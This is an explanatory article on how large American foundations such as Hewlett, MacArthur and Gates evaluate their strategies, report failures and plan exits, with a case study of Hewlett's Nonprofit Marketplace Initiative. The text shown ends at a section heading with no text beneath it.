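# How foundations review their strategies and report failure, and what AI safety funders have taken from them

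## What are strategy retrospectives, failure reports and third-party evaluations?

A foundation is an organisation that gives away money, usually from the returns on invested wealth called an endowment. Its grantees are the organisations and people it funds to do the work. Some large American foundations, including the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Gates Foundation, sometimes review years of grants to see what the money achieved.

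A strategy retrospective is a review of what a group of grants with a common goal achieved and whether they were worth making, carried out during or after the grants. In a failure report, a funder publicly says that a grant or a whole strategy fell short and explains why. A third-party evaluation is an assessment by an outside firm or research institute, which the foundation usually chooses and pays. All three are relevant to AI safety funders, which are the foundations, funds and advisers that direct money to reducing severe risks from advanced AI.

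### Why a foundation can fail without noticing

A donor can move wealth into an American foundation's endowment more or less tax-free, and the endowment then grows mostly tax-free. The law requires little in return. A foundation must pay out at least 5 percent of its assets each year, with running costs counting towards the total, and file an annual tax form with basic facts about its trustees, staff, salaries and assets. The political theorist Rob Reich, who described these rules in Boston Review in 2013, pointed out that no law requires a foundation to evaluate its grants or publish any evaluations it does make.

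Reich compared foundations with companies and governments. A company whose products nobody wants loses customers to rivals and closes, and politicians with bad policies can lose the next election. The Gates Foundation made $3.4 billion of grants in 2011, and people who thought those grants foolish had no product to stop buying and no official to vote out. Grantees see the work up close and could complain, but they also hope for another grant. In Boston Review's *Co-opting Nonprofits*, a contributor to the same debate who had done field research among nonprofits reported hearing many complaints about funders, almost none of which reached the funders. The public policy scholar Peter Frumkin added in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Failure in Philanthropy* that large foundations keep receiving applications however badly their past grants turned out.

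Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich from someone working inside a foundation, disputes this picture by comparing foundations to the US Supreme Court. It argues that justices don't face voters but still care about their reputations and fear a backlash from legislators, and that foundations are more exposed to legislators than courts are. This is probably right, and it helps explain why critics often find foundations timid on politically sensitive subjects. But these pressures discourage foundations from giving offence, and a foundation can spend $50 million on a strategy that changes nothing without offending anyone.

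Reich defends foundations because they don't answer to voters or customers and can therefore fund long, risky experiments that no one else will try. He presumes that society learns from the experiments that fail, but it can do so only if someone measures the results and shares them.

Foundations find it hard to measure their effects, even when they want to. Buteau and Glickman (2018), in *Understanding & Sharing What Works*, give the main reasons: a foundation is usually one step removed from the change it seeks, it is one of many funders, and the effects may take decades to appear. They surveyed 119 chief executives of foundations that give at least $5 million a year. Fewer than half said they understood very or extremely well what was not working in their programmes, compared with 77 percent for their foundation's internal operations.

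### From one grant to a whole foundation

When people say that a foundation failed, they may mean anything from a single grant to the whole foundation, so the amounts of money involved can differ greatly. The next unit above a single grant is a cluster, a small group of grants with complementary aims. A strategy is a set of grants meant to reach one stated goal by one stated route, and foundations often call it an initiative when it has an end date. Every strategy has a theory of change, a written account of the steps by which the grants are supposed to achieve the goal. A large strategy may be divided into substrategies, each with its own theory of change. A programme, such as environment or education, may contain several strategies.

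Success or failure at one level does not imply the same result at the next. A strategy can fail even when a grantee delivers everything it promised, or reach its goal even when half of its grants fail.

Hewlett mostly evaluates its work at levels between the single grant and the whole foundation. *Evaluation Principles and Practices* (Twersky, Arbreton and Trivedi, 2019), the foundation's guide for its own staff, advises evaluating strategies, substrategies and clusters of grants, and a single grant only when it is big enough to work like an initiative. It also warns that a single evaluation typically can't show whether a strategy has succeeded, so staff have to combine several smaller evaluations with their own records of progress. Evaluating the whole foundation is harder still, because there is no common unit for the results of Hewlett's arts grants around San Francisco Bay and its grants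 for reproductive health in Africa.

### Four documents, and who controls them

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Foundation staff | The board and senior staff | To decide whether to renew, change or stop the funding |
| Published retrospective | Staff, or a consultant working with them | Grantees, other funders, the public | To explain what a strategy achieved and whether it was worth doing |
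| Failure report | The funder, in its own name | Other funders, the public | To admit that work fell short and explain why |
| Third-party evaluation | An outside firm or institute | Staff first, then grantees and often the public | To test the foundation's assumptions with independently gathered evidence |

These categories overlap. A consultant's evaluation may supply most of the facts in a retrospective, and an internal exercise can have the content of a failure report without being made public. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Learning from Foundations' Mistakes*, Hewlett once held what looked like an internal contest in which each grantmaking department picked a grant that had fallen short and analysed what went wrong.

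Of the three, the third-party evaluation has the best claim to independence, but at Hewlett the programme staff who run a strategy also commission its evaluation. They draft the questions, choose the evaluator (preferably after comparing several), provide background papers and decide whether the evaluator should offer recommendations. Before the report is released, they review it for sensitive material, with help from the communications and legal departments where needed. Twersky and colleagues put the normal cost of this process at 1.5 to 2 percent of the grantmaking budget.

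Hewlett instructs its evaluators to be candid and leave out flattery. Outside evaluators have a good deal of freedom over their findings, but less over the questions they address. The foundation's default is to publish the results of every evaluation, though sometimes only as a summary or a set of slides. It allows exceptions where publication could materially harm grantees or the foundation's strategies, and the exception for strategies could be interpreted broadly.

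Nearly three-quarters of the chief executives in Buteau and Glickman's study said their foundations work with outside consultants. More than half valued the outside or unbiased view. Almost a third of those interviewed complained that consultants sometimes fail to understand the foundation or its field. Hewlett addressed that problem in its cybersecurity policy grants by hiring an evaluation firm together with a firm that knew the subject.

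A failure report is more useful than a confession if other people can learn from it. Frumkin contrasts two American attempts to move families off welfare. In the first, the Rockefeller Foundation paid four local organisations between 1982 and 1988 to train single mothers from minority groups for work. The project enrolled 3,965 women, and evaluators randomly assigned applicants either to the programme or to a comparison group that had to look for help elsewhere. After 30 months, three of the four sites showed no significant effect on earnings or welfare dependency. Rockefeller documented this in several volumes, which also examined why the fourth site did better.

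The second attempt was a Chicago programme to which the television host Oprah Winfrey promised $3 million in 1994. By 1996 it had spent $1.3 million and served seven families. It then closed without a public report or an available outside evaluation. Frumkin calls the Rockefeller project a constructive failure and the Chicago one an unconstructive failure. The labels are useful, but Giloth and Gewirtz (2009) caution in *Philanthropy and Mistakes* that the line between the two kinds of failure can blur, as can the line between failure and success.

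### Evaluation before, during and after

Evaluators also sort their work by timing and purpose. A formative evaluation takes place while the grants are running, to improve plans that can still change. A summative evaluation judges the results at or near the end. Foundations commission summative evaluations when a strategy is due for renewal or at an exit (a planned departure from a strategy or field, including the notice and final grants that grantees receive). In a developmental evaluation, the evaluator joins the team while it is still designing the strategy, asks awkward questions and shares evidence as it comes in.

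Hewlett's Deeper Learning strategy, which began in 2010, aimed to have 8 million American pupils, about 15 percent of those in public schools, learning higher-order skills by 2017. A formative evaluation in 2013 checked the strategy's assumptions and recommended changes. Staff then commissioned evaluations of separate clusters and, in 2016, a summative evaluation of the whole strategy from 2010 to 2015.

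Hewlett chose developmental evaluation for the first three years of its Madison Initiative, which tried to strengthen American democracy, and Congress in particular. The evaluators drew a map of the political system that helped staff see gaps in their thinking and change where they gave money. It helped less with decisions about particular clusters of grants, and the team later turned to smaller evaluations of those. An evaluator who has helped shape a strategy is also probably the wrong person to do the final evaluation of it.

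A foundation that leaves evaluation to the end may be unable to judge long-term effects. In 2004, Hewlett began making small grants to help its grantees with planning, fundraising and management, and it commissioned the first evaluation of them ten years later. The evaluators confirmed that the grants had produced the promised plans and campaigns, but they could not tell whether grantees were stronger in the long run because nobody had collected the data consistently.

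### Three ways to fall short

Suppose a foundation wants to get lead water pipes out of people's homes and gives a grantee $1 million. Its theory of change is that the grantee will test the tap water in ten towns and publish the results, residents will read them and press their councils, the councils will ask the state for money, and voters will approve a bond that pays for new pipes in 20,000 homes. Staff write down beforehand that they see a one in four chance of getting the pipes replaced, and that the vote is the step most likely to fail.

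The grantee may not carry out the plan. If it can't find chemists, tests the water in only two towns and publishes no results, the foundation learns something about the grantee but not whether test results lead residents to act.

A grant can also fail because its theory of change is wrong, even if the grantee does everything it promised. Residents in all ten towns might read the results and buy kitchen filters instead of pressing their councils to act, in which case a more competent grantee would do no better.

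A grant can also fail even though it was a sound bet. Residents complain, councils ask, and the bond reaches the ballot, but voters reject it by 51 percent to 49. Staff knew beforehand that this was the more likely result, and they might reasonably make the same grant again.

Checking only the pipes would show the same 20,000 homes with the same lead in all three cases. Evaluators call this a black box evaluation because it records only what went in and what came out. In *The Essence of Program Theory*, Funnell and Rogers explain the remedy with the example of a programme that gives people an apple a day to improve their health. If their health does not improve, the evaluator checks each step in turn: whether the apples arrived, whether people ate them and whether their vitamin C levels rose. If the apples never arrived, the implementation failed (the programme was "not done right"). If people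 ate the apples and their vitamin C levels rose but their health stayed the same, the theory failed. If the apples arrived but people didn't eat them, the failure is harder to classify, because a plan for getting people to eat fruit is itself a theory about how people behave.

This way of thinking is at least half a century old. Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, took it from the sociologist Edward Suchman, who distinguished programme failure, where the programme does not start the expected causal process, from theory failure, where the process runs but does not have the desired effect. One of their cases shows how easily the two kinds of failure are confused. A Florida county set up a scheme to coordinate services for patients leaving state mental hospitals, and researchers compared it with a similar county that had no such scheme. In the county with the scheme,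 46.9 percent of patients returned to hospital, compared with 38.5 percent in the other.

The scheme did not deliver prompt care. Only 36.3 percent of its patients had contact with a community service within a month of leaving hospital, compared with 81.3 percent elsewhere. Its results may look like evidence against aftercare, but they cannot show whether prompt care works. Chatterjee and colleagues nevertheless read them as some support for theories that trace mental illness to social conditions, which the data do not seem to justify.

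### Hits-based giving, and failure without a mistake

Suchman's scheme, in which a theory either holds or does not, has no category for a sound bet that loses. Such bets matter a great deal to funders who practise hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes make up for the rest. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* explains the reasoning with two grants of $1 million each. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Multiplying each result by its probability gives an expected value of 500 deaths prevented in both cases, so the funder regards the two grants as equally good. Coefficient Giving published the original version of this argument in 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, and said then that it was open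 to funding work more than 90 percent likely to fail. Both versions compare the approach to venture capital and cite the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, as a success large enough to make up for many failures.

For a funder of this kind, a failure is not necessarily a mistake. A mistake is a decision that was unreasonable given what staff knew or could have found out at the time, whatever the outcome. A reckless grant is still a mistake if it happens to succeed, and a theory of change may have been well worth testing even if it proves wrong.

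The lead pipe campaign illustrates the second question. A 25 percent chance of replacing the pipes in 20,000 homes gives an expected 5,000 homes. If the foundation could instead have paid plumbers $5,000 a home, its $1 million would have replaced the pipes in 200 homes. Judged by homes alone, the campaign was the worse choice only if its true chance of success was below 1 percent. Losing the vote is weak evidence that the chance was that low, since a campaign with a 25 percent chance usually loses too. Better evidence would come from what staff could have checked beforehand, such as an opinion poll, and from how often the bets they rate at 25 percent succeed. The calculation must also include any harm. Coefficient Giving notes that a badly run advocacy campaign can set back its own cause, and says that it weighs the worst plausible case as well as the best.

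A funder can describe any disappointment afterwards as a sound bet that lost. Funders can guard against this by writing down the goal and the odds of success in advance. Coefficient Giving says it does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like, and that its staff forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts over time. It also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which is a reason to check them.

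Coefficient Giving's examples of its own bets that have not succeeded so far include research on gene drives, a genetic technology for combating malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. They also include advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, where most of the proposed public funding never came through. Coefficient Giving accepts such cases as part of pursuing large successes. It does not give the odds of success that its staff estimated at the start, so readers cannot tell whether these were good bets.

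## How does a large foundation decide whether to continue, change or end a strategy?

Hewlett, MacArthur and Gates each review their strategies on a different schedule. Hewlett rethinks most of its strategies about every five years. MacArthur gave its four biggest strategies an end date when it launched them. Gates has held reviews every year, and it does not expect its staff to evaluate what a whole strategy achieved. At all three, the people who run a strategy have a large say in what evidence to collect about it.

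### Setting the terms at the start

A reviewer needs something to compare the results with, so preparation for a review begins before the first grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *Implementing a Big Bet or an Enduring Commitment* (2017) lists questions for staff to answer at this stage. They have to state a goal tied to a place and a date, a hypothesis about how the grants will achieve it, and the routes they considered but rejected. They choose which indicators to track and when to assess progress. They also consider whether they already know of conditions that would suggest an exit.

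That last question is probably the most valuable, because staff find it easier to name a reason for quitting before they have spent years on the work. The funder of the lead pipe campaign, for example, might write down that it will stop if fewer than three of the ten councils have asked the state for money after two years. But MacArthur's list doesn't require staff to act on the conditions they name.

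Hewlett's staff write an evaluation plan at the same stage, built around the assumptions in the theory of change. Twersky and colleagues give the example of a funder that backs a new model, hoping it will work and then spread. The funder assumes that capable organisations exist to run the model, that others will want to adopt it, and that someone will pay for the expansion. An evaluator can check each assumption long before the final results are in.

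### Hewlett's five-year cycle

Since 2016, Hewlett has divided the life of a strategy into four stages: origination, implementation, refresh (a thorough rethink of the strategy) and exit. An outside evaluation of at least a key part of the strategy should begin within three years of its launch or last refresh, so that the findings arrive before the next refresh.

Staff can't evaluate everything, so Twersky and colleagues tell them to prioritize work where a decision is close, the approach is unproven, the risks are high or the most money is going. They also tell staff to ask what evidence would change their minds, and to reconsider paying for an evaluation if no affordable evidence would. This saves money, but it also gives a team that is certain of its strategy a reason not to test it. The three-year rule provides some protection against that.

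Hewlett sorts its evaluation questions under five headings:

- whether the foundation and its grantees carried out the plan
- what changed, and why
- how far the grants contributed to any lasting change
- how the political and funding landscape shifted
- whether the assumptions in the theory of change held

The guide illustrates good and bad questions with an imaginary network of 100 local groups in which teachers help one another improve. "Was the theory of change successful?" is a bad question, because nobody has said whether achieving 60 percent of what the funder hoped for would count as success. Better questions are to what extent teachers adopted improved methods and how much their students' learning improved. None of the five headings covers whether the same money would have done more good in a different strategy, although a board has to consider this when it renews a strategy.

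At a refresh, staff bring together evidence from several sources. For the 2018 refresh of Hewlett's conservation strategy in western North America, an outside consultant combined a five-year retrospective, evaluations of separate clusters, a study of equity and diversity among grantees, and research on working with rural communities. The new strategy emphasized local solutions that a wider range of people would help develop and defend.

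Evaluations can also change who gets money within a strategy. An earlier evaluation had recommended spending more on classroom practice, so Hewlett's Deeper Learning team knew that its budget for education policy was about to shrink. It hired the evaluation firm ORS Impact to assess the policy grantees, and together they placed each one on a grid by its capacity to influence policy and its alignment with the strategy. Organisations that scored high on both received longer, larger and more flexible grants, and those that scored low on both received a final grant. Among the rest, Hewlett chose to invest more in the influential but less aligned organisations than in the aligned but weaker ones.

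Sometimes a foundation changes the goal itself. After evaluators tested the Madison Initiative's premises on outsiders, the team changed its goal from reversing political polarisation to helping political institutions cope with it. This may well have been a sensible response to evidence, but the new goal is easier, and anyone judging the initiative later has to decide which goal to use. The board decided whether to renew and expand the initiative, but the team whose work was under review prepared the 2016 request, which cited the evaluation findings as one of its main sources.

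### What Hewlett found when it checked its own evaluations

Hewlett has also assessed the quality of its evaluations. For *The Value of our Evaluations* (2018), Arbreton, Trivedi and Twersky rated 46 evaluations that programme staff commissioned between 2009 and 2016, and interviewed the staff about them. All three worked on the report for Hewlett, so this was a self-assessment, but some of the results are unflattering.

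Spending on evaluation rose from $1.5 million in 2013, or 0.7 percent of grants, to $3.1 million in 2016, or 1.3 percent. The board had approved a target of about 2 percent. Staff changes, partly due to the foundation's term limits, had delayed some evaluations. Some staff and grantees were tired of being evaluated, and some staff feared that the time and money would be wasted. The authors recommended a benchmark of 1.5 to 2 percent, which the 2019 guide later adopted.

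Hewlett's evaluations mostly affected decisions smaller than whether to continue a strategy. Of those commissioned from 2013 onwards, 52 percent informed decisions about particular grants or grantees, and 38 percent informed decisions about a strategy, down from 71 percent in the earlier group. Arbreton and colleagues were not alarmed by the fall, because Hewlett was commissioning more evaluations of small pieces of work and more at exit, when the strategy was ending anyway. But staff said that exit evaluations came too late to help the strategies they examined.

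Only 38 percent of the evaluations in the later group compared their findings with a benchmark, such as an earlier period, a stated target or a similar effort elsewhere. Without a benchmark, a board can learn that a strategy produced some progress but not whether that progress was a good result for the money spent.

Hewlett made 45 percent of the later evaluations public in some form, compared with 29 percent of the earlier ones. Staff who had not published said that some reports were too long or too sparse for outsiders, that some subjects were too sensitive, and that it took time to present findings without harming grantees. Better evaluations were more likely to be widely shared, so the public record probably makes Hewlett's evaluations look better than they were on average.

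### MacArthur's Big Bets

When Julia Stasch became president of MacArthur in 2014, the foundation listed 18 programmes on its website. By the time she left in 2019, it was winding down 13 areas of work to make room for a few Big Bets, large strategies that each address one problem and have a deadline. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* gives the funding for each of the four Big Bets that began under Stasch.

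| Big Bet | Grants | Organisations funded | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Challenges | $130.2 million | 94 | 2023 |
| On Nigeria (anti-corruption) | $139.5 million | 124 | 2024 |
| Criminal Justice | $323.1 million | 127 | 2025 |
| Climate Solutions | $458.7 million | 138 | 2026 |

The MacArthur Foundation's *Design/Build* (2017) divides a strategy into three stages. The goal and deadline are meant to stay fixed while the plan for reaching the goal changes. In the first stage, staff study the problem, perhaps make some exploratory grants, and write a case for the board to endorse. In the second, they make grants under work plans that cover only 18 months and revisit those plans at least every quarter. They leave part of the budget unassigned to fund new ideas. In the third stage, they end the strategy.

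The MacArthur Foundation hires an outside evaluator, which it calls a learning partner, when work on a strategy begins. According to its *Our Approach to Evaluation*, evaluators gather four kinds of information. Landscape information covers how the field is changing. In criminal justice, that might be a new sentencing law. Feedback, such as grantees' complaints about paperwork, covers what MacArthur is doing well or badly as a funder. Outcomes are the progress visible so far, such as a fall in one county's jail population. Impact is MacArthur's contribution to the larger change it wants, such as a lasting fall in jail populations across the country. MacArthur evaluates whole strategies and portfolios, never individual grants.

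Staff set dates in advance for the foundation to decide whether to continue a strategy. In a formal Strategy Review, the board compares the evidence with the results the strategy was supposed to produce by its deadline. In February 2021, for example, MacArthur published an outside assessment of its grantmaking strategy on nuclear issues and told grantees that it would end the strategy.

A Big Bet can end because its time is up, because outside events have made success impossible, because it succeeded early or because it did not produce the intended results. Even a bet that is going well ends when its time is up. This is the main difference from Hewlett's cycle, in which a strategy can be refreshed indefinitely, and from MacArthur's own Enduring Commitments, which are areas it intends to keep funding.

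A deadline forces a decision that staff and grantees would both rather postpone. Several grantees told Inside Philanthropy that deadlines suit some problems badly, since changing a prison system or a treaty can take decades. Amir Pasic, who heads a school of philanthropy at Indiana University, thinks big bets make most sense when a problem is urgent. Deadlines seem most useful where a foundation can expect real signs of progress before time runs out, though it can judge that only roughly at the start.

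### Gates and its annual reviews

The Gates Foundation also organises its money by strategy, but its *Evaluation Policy* says teams are "not expected to use evaluation to sum up the results of foundation strategies." The policy explains that Gates usually can't separate the effect of its own money from that of its partners, and that its leaders care more about how to use resources well from now on.

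Evaluation is a high priority when results are hard to see and nobody knows what works, as when a grantee tries to change people's behaviour or improve a health service. It is a low priority when results are easy to observe, or when the grant funds basic science or a product still in development. A vaccine trial, for example, already tests the vaccine, so a separate evaluation would add little.

Leaders use evaluations, grantees' reports, national statistics, computer models, expert opinion and judgement to decide whether to refine a strategy. Alliance magazine's *How the Gates Foundation reviews its strategies*, an older account from inside the foundation, describes a review season in the first three months of each year. The foundation had almost 30 strategy teams when the account was written. A yearly review lets the foundation change a strategy sooner than a five-year cycle would. But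 an outsider can't easily check a decision that rests on so many kinds of evidence, especially when there is no overall evaluation to read.

The policy states that practice varied between teams and aims to make it more systematic. *Mainstreaming at the Gates Foundation* (2025), an outside report by Scaling Community of Practice on how Gates expands successful programmes, still found that the foundation could further standardise monitoring and evaluation and do more to help teams learn from one another.

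Gates now plans to close by 2045, so any programme meant to continue after that will need a government, a company or another donor to take over. The Scaling Community of Practice report argues that this, along with falling international aid, makes lasting expansion more important. Future reviews should therefore give more weight to whether a programme can survive without Gates. As of December 2026, no public account was found of how the planned closure has changed the annual reviews.

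### How independent is an outside evaluator?

Foundation leaders interviewed for *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017) warned that grantees and foundation staff both tend to describe progress favourably so that the funding continues. Outside evaluators are useful partly because they have no stake in the grants and can correct for this, although they still work for the foundation.

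| | Hewlett | MacArthur | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the evaluation | A firm that programme staff choose | A learning partner hired at the start | Often the grantee; staff may hire an outsider if the grantee lacks the skills and the question matters |
| Who sets the questions | Programme staff, with advice from grantees | Mainly programme leaders, with the evaluation office | The programme officer and the grantee |
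| Who releases the findings | The foundation, after staff review | The foundation | Programme officers, who also enter each evaluation in a central registry |

The foundation normally pays in all three cases. Hewlett's staff also have reason to keep the questions narrow, since their guide warns that a vague question leaves the evaluator "too much discretion" over what counts as success. Narrow questions produce more useful reports, but they also mean that the foundation defines success.

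Hewlett sends evaluators editorial guidance with every contract, covering the changes it most often requests in drafts. It asks them to be candid, credit achievements to grantees, avoid portraying Hewlett's staff as "puppet masters", and flag any criticism of a named grantee so that staff can decide how to share it. The last request protects small organisations from public embarrassment by a powerful funder, but it also means readers may learn that a strategy had weak grantees without learning which ones.

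Evaluators may soften their findings without being asked. Some Hewlett staff complained to Arbreton and colleagues that the recommendations they received were "G-rated" or "soft-pedaled". Many evaluators have a motive to soften their findings, because the foundation they are evaluating might later hire them. In a 2019 survey of 161 foundations by the Center for Evaluation Innovation, an American nonprofit, 69 percent of the senior evaluation staff who answered had previously worked as consultants to foundations.

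Evaluations seem to be better when evaluators compete for the contract. When Hewlett's staff considered several candidates, the evaluations had clearer purposes and much stronger questions, and staff used and shared them in more ways. Arbreton and colleagues caution that these contracts were also larger, so competition may not be the cause.

A standing evaluator like MacArthur's knows the work well and can report while there is still time to act, but a firm that has advised on a strategy for years is partly judging its own advice when it assesses the results. According to Itad's *What makes adaptive learning partnerships work in complex systems* (2026), learning partners are moving from evaluating performance towards helping staff learn and adapt. Itad is the consultancy that worked on the Nigeria bet, and one of its staff co-wrote an article about the partnership with a member of MacArthur's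 staff.

Outside evaluations are most reliable on whether the grants did what the foundation expected. They are less reliable on whether the foundation chose the right goal, because foundations rarely ask evaluators to judge that.

### The staff and money behind the reviews

Few foundations have Hewlett's resources. *Benchmarking Foundation Evaluation Practices 2020* (Beer, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a 2019 survey, which went mainly to foundations giving at least $10 million a year. The typical respondent had one full-time evaluation employee and almost 16 programme staff, compared with 10 programme staff for each evaluator in 2015. Larger foundations had more programme staff but not correspondingly more evaluators.

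The median evaluation unit had $525,000 a year for grants and contracts, but only 40 foundations supplied a figure. That median probably overstates the typical budget, since more than half of the wider group spent less than $200,000 a year on outside evaluators. Hewlett's median evaluation contract in 2016 was $137,000, so $200,000 would not pay for two evaluations at that price.

At 61 percent of foundations, some staff with evaluation duties also had grantmaking duties, up from 42 percent in 2015. Forty-two percent of respondents rated their senior management as poor at considering evaluation results when judging staff performance. The most common difficulty was getting meaningful insights for the foundation from evaluations, which 73 percent found at least somewhat challenging.

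The Center repeated the survey in 2023. *2023 Benchmarking Foundation Learning & Evaluation Practices* (Lopez, Athanasiades and colleagues, 2023) used answers from 106 foundations, about a third fewer than in 2019, and focused more on racial equity and social justice. Changes between the two surveys may partly reflect which foundations answered.

### What a careful exit contains

After the board decides to end a strategy, the foundation can still handle the exit well or badly. Halfway through its ten-year programme Building Healthy Communities, The California Endowment, a health foundation, commissioned a study of exits. The researchers interviewed 30 people, most of them leaders at 17 foundations including the Endowment itself. Only a handful had seen a local programme through to a complete exit, so their advice reflects experience and opinion rather than a test of which exits work best.

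They agreed that planning should begin early, ideally when the foundation designs the programme, and that grantees need clear notice. A representative of the Mott Foundation said that a funder asked about future money should answer "yes", "no" or "we don't know", but never "maybe", which creates false hope. Foundations can easily send mixed signals by accident, because they often increase their activity in the final years while preparing to leave. Grantees should also hear the news directly. According to the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), when MacArthur left Mexico, its staff met or called 80 organisations before the public announcement.

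Final grants give grantees time to prepare for the end of funding. Under MacArthur Foundation guidance, this ending phase typically lasts two to five years and may include a capstone, a time-limited project meant as the culmination of the work. Staff also write an exit paper recording why the work is ending, what the strategy was and which grants they made. Some of the final money should go towards making grantees less dependent on the funder. The Skillman Foundation in Detroit, for example, set up a centre that helped its grantees collect better data, which made them more attractive to other donors.

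Finding those donors is the part foundations most often neglect. Few of the people Cao Yu and colleagues interviewed said their foundations had put enough staff time and money into it from the beginning. The researchers recommend that funders introduce grantees to other donors and bring donors together around the problem well before their own funding ends.

The interviewees disagreed about whether to set end dates in advance. A fixed date focuses attention, but it can also end a community's funding just as its work gains momentum. Some preferred to decide the timing after seeing what remained unfinished. MacArthur once kept funding half of the communities in a local programme beyond its original ten-year commitment. Extending funding based on progress is risky, because the communities that progress most often had the most resources to begin with.

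Exits are also hard on the foundation's own staff. Some leave when they see the foundation is leaving their field, and those who stay have to plan the exit on top of their normal work. One leader whose foundation spent two years on the process wished it had hired a specialist in organisational change.

MacArthur followed much of this advice with its Big Bets. It began talking to grantees about ending them in 2021, announced the decision publicly in September 2022, and provided final grants, training and introductions to other donors. Still, criminal justice grantees were losing a major funder, which had supplied a quarter of the $427 million that American grantmakers gave to such work from 2014 to 2018. The John Howard Association, a prison watchdog in Chicago, had known since 2022 that its current grant would be the last. Its director praised MacArthur's clarity but still expected the loss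 of funding to hurt.

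## Was Hewlett right to end its attempt to change how individuals give?

The Hewlett Foundation launched its Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative in 2006 to persuade ordinary Americans to give more of their money to charities that could show good results. In March 2014, the foundation announced that it was ending the initiative because it was not on course to reach its goal. Hewlett was probably right to stop, but the goal was so ambitious that we can learn little from the miss about whether the money did any good.

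### The plan and its target

Fay Twersky, who directed Hewlett's Effective Philanthropy Group, told Alliance magazine that the idea of changing how individuals give came from research showing that they supply 70 percent of American giving. Hewlett aimed for good information about charities' performance to influence 10 percent of individual giving, or about $20 billion a year, by 2015.

Hewlett Foundation and McKinsey's *The Nonprofit Marketplace* (2008) compared charity with stock exchanges and eBay, where buyers can find out what they are getting. The hypothesis was that donors with similar information would send more money to the charities doing the best work. A later call for bids, the Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of the Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative* (2011), lists three things that had to happen first:

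1. Good information about charities' performance must exist (supply).
2. Donors must want it (demand).
3. Donors must be able to get hold of it (architecture).

The main grantee, GuideStar, collected data on charities and distributed it through companies such as Fidelity and Facebook. Charity Navigator rated charities, and GiveWell analysed them in more depth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Ends Effort to Get Donors to Make Dispassionate Choices on Giving* (2014) put the initiative's cost at $12 million over eight years, including $3.6 million for GuideStar, $575,000 for Charity Navigator and $500,000 for GiveWell. Hewlett's own figure, counted from 2001, had reached $16.5 million by 2011.

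Hewlett launched the initiative before it knew much about donors. *Creating An Online Information Marketplace For Giving*, a Stanford teaching case (Chang and Meehan, 2008), describes the programme officer, Jacob Harold, and the foundation's president, Paul Brest, still discussing what to do in this field in the autumn of 2007. According to the 2008 paper, "surprisingly little is known" about how to help donors make good decisions. Brest had written in 2006 that personal giving might sometimes be too emotional for rational analysis to affect. Given how little it knew, Hewlett seems to have set the 10 percent target more as an ambition than as a forecast.

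### What the donor survey found

Three years after the launch, Hewlett helped pay for a study of donors. The foundation's grant record, *Hope Consulting* (2009), shows that it contributed $40,000, which is very little to spend testing an assumption on which millions of dollars depended.

Hope Consulting's *Money for Good* (2010) surveyed 4,000 people online, all from households with incomes above $80,000. Such households are the richest 30 percent in the United States and make about 75 percent of individual donations. Half of the respondents had household incomes above $300,000. Respondents reported both what they cared about and what they had done, and the answers were very different.

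| What respondents said or did | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| Said they paid close attention to charities' performance | 85% |
| Said so, and also did some research before giving | 32% |
| Researched performance in particular | 21% |
| Gave on the basis of how charities compared | 3% |

Among donors who did research, most wanted reassurance about a charity they had already picked. Sixty-three percent used the research to decide whether to give to that charity, and only 13 percent used it to choose between several. About three-quarters spent less than two hours on it. One focus group participant said, "I'm not a mini-foundation; don't treat me like one." Donors were also very loyal, with 78 percent of the money going to gifts they were almost certain to repeat the following year.

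The theory of change therefore failed mainly at the second step, demand. Kramer, who succeeded Brest as president, told Albilal in an interview in *Funder's Forum* that the grantees did what Hewlett asked, but donors did not respond.

Hewlett also found problems with the supply of data, which varied a lot in quality and reliability. Lucy Bernholz, one of its lead evaluators, said that rating groups covered only about 10,000 of nearly a million charities. But Charity Navigator's chief executive, Ken Berger, told the Chronicle that the 7,300 charities it rated received $55 billion a year, about half of what individuals gave to non-religious charities. Ratings covered a much larger share of donations than of charities, so low coverage probably doesn't explain why so few donors compared charities.

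The survey is less conclusive about the 10 percent target, because Hewlett never pinned down what "influenced" meant. If a donor had to compare charities, the share was 3 percent. If it was enough to look up a charity's performance, the share was 21 percent, already double the target, although much of what those donors read was probably not the high-quality information Hewlett had in mind. (These are also shares of people, while the target was a share of money.)

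Hewlett's leaders also described the target in different ways. The announced target was for information to influence 10 percent of donations, Kramer wrote of making 10 percent of donors more evidence-based, and Twersky told Hartnell that the goal was to move 10 percent of giving from less effective organisations to highly effective ones. Twersky's version is much harder to achieve. A donor who reads a good analysis of a favourite charity and then gives to it as usual could count towards the announced target but not towards Twersky's.

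### The Arabella evaluation

In August 2011 Hewlett invited bids of up to $200,000 for an outside evaluation. It wanted to know whether donors had changed their behaviour, whether its grants had helped, and how well its staff had run the initiative. It also asked for a way to track donor behaviour over time, which it still lacked five years after the launch.

Until then, staff had tracked four figures each year: the money given through good charity websites, the use of those websites, the number of charity profiles and the number of data links between the main platforms. All four could rise even if no donors chose better charities.

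The consultancy Arabella Advisors completed the evaluation in 2012. Hewlett summarized it as showing that the grants "have not made much of a dent" in how donors behaved. The Chronicle reported that good information was influencing nowhere near $20 billion of giving. Hewlett linked to the evaluation when it announced the exit, but no public copy was found as of December 2026. Without one, readers can't check how Arabella measured influence or whether it found gains too small to matter for the target.

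By then Hewlett also had a second donor study, GuideStar and Hope Consulting's *Money For Good II*, which it had funded with Gates and the company Liquidnet. The study estimated that better information could influence about 5 percent of donations a year, half of Hewlett's target. Even that figure was optimistic, because it was based on what donors, advisers and foundation staff would consider doing if they got the information they wanted (GuideStar and Hope Consulting, 2011).

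### How Hewlett ended the initiative

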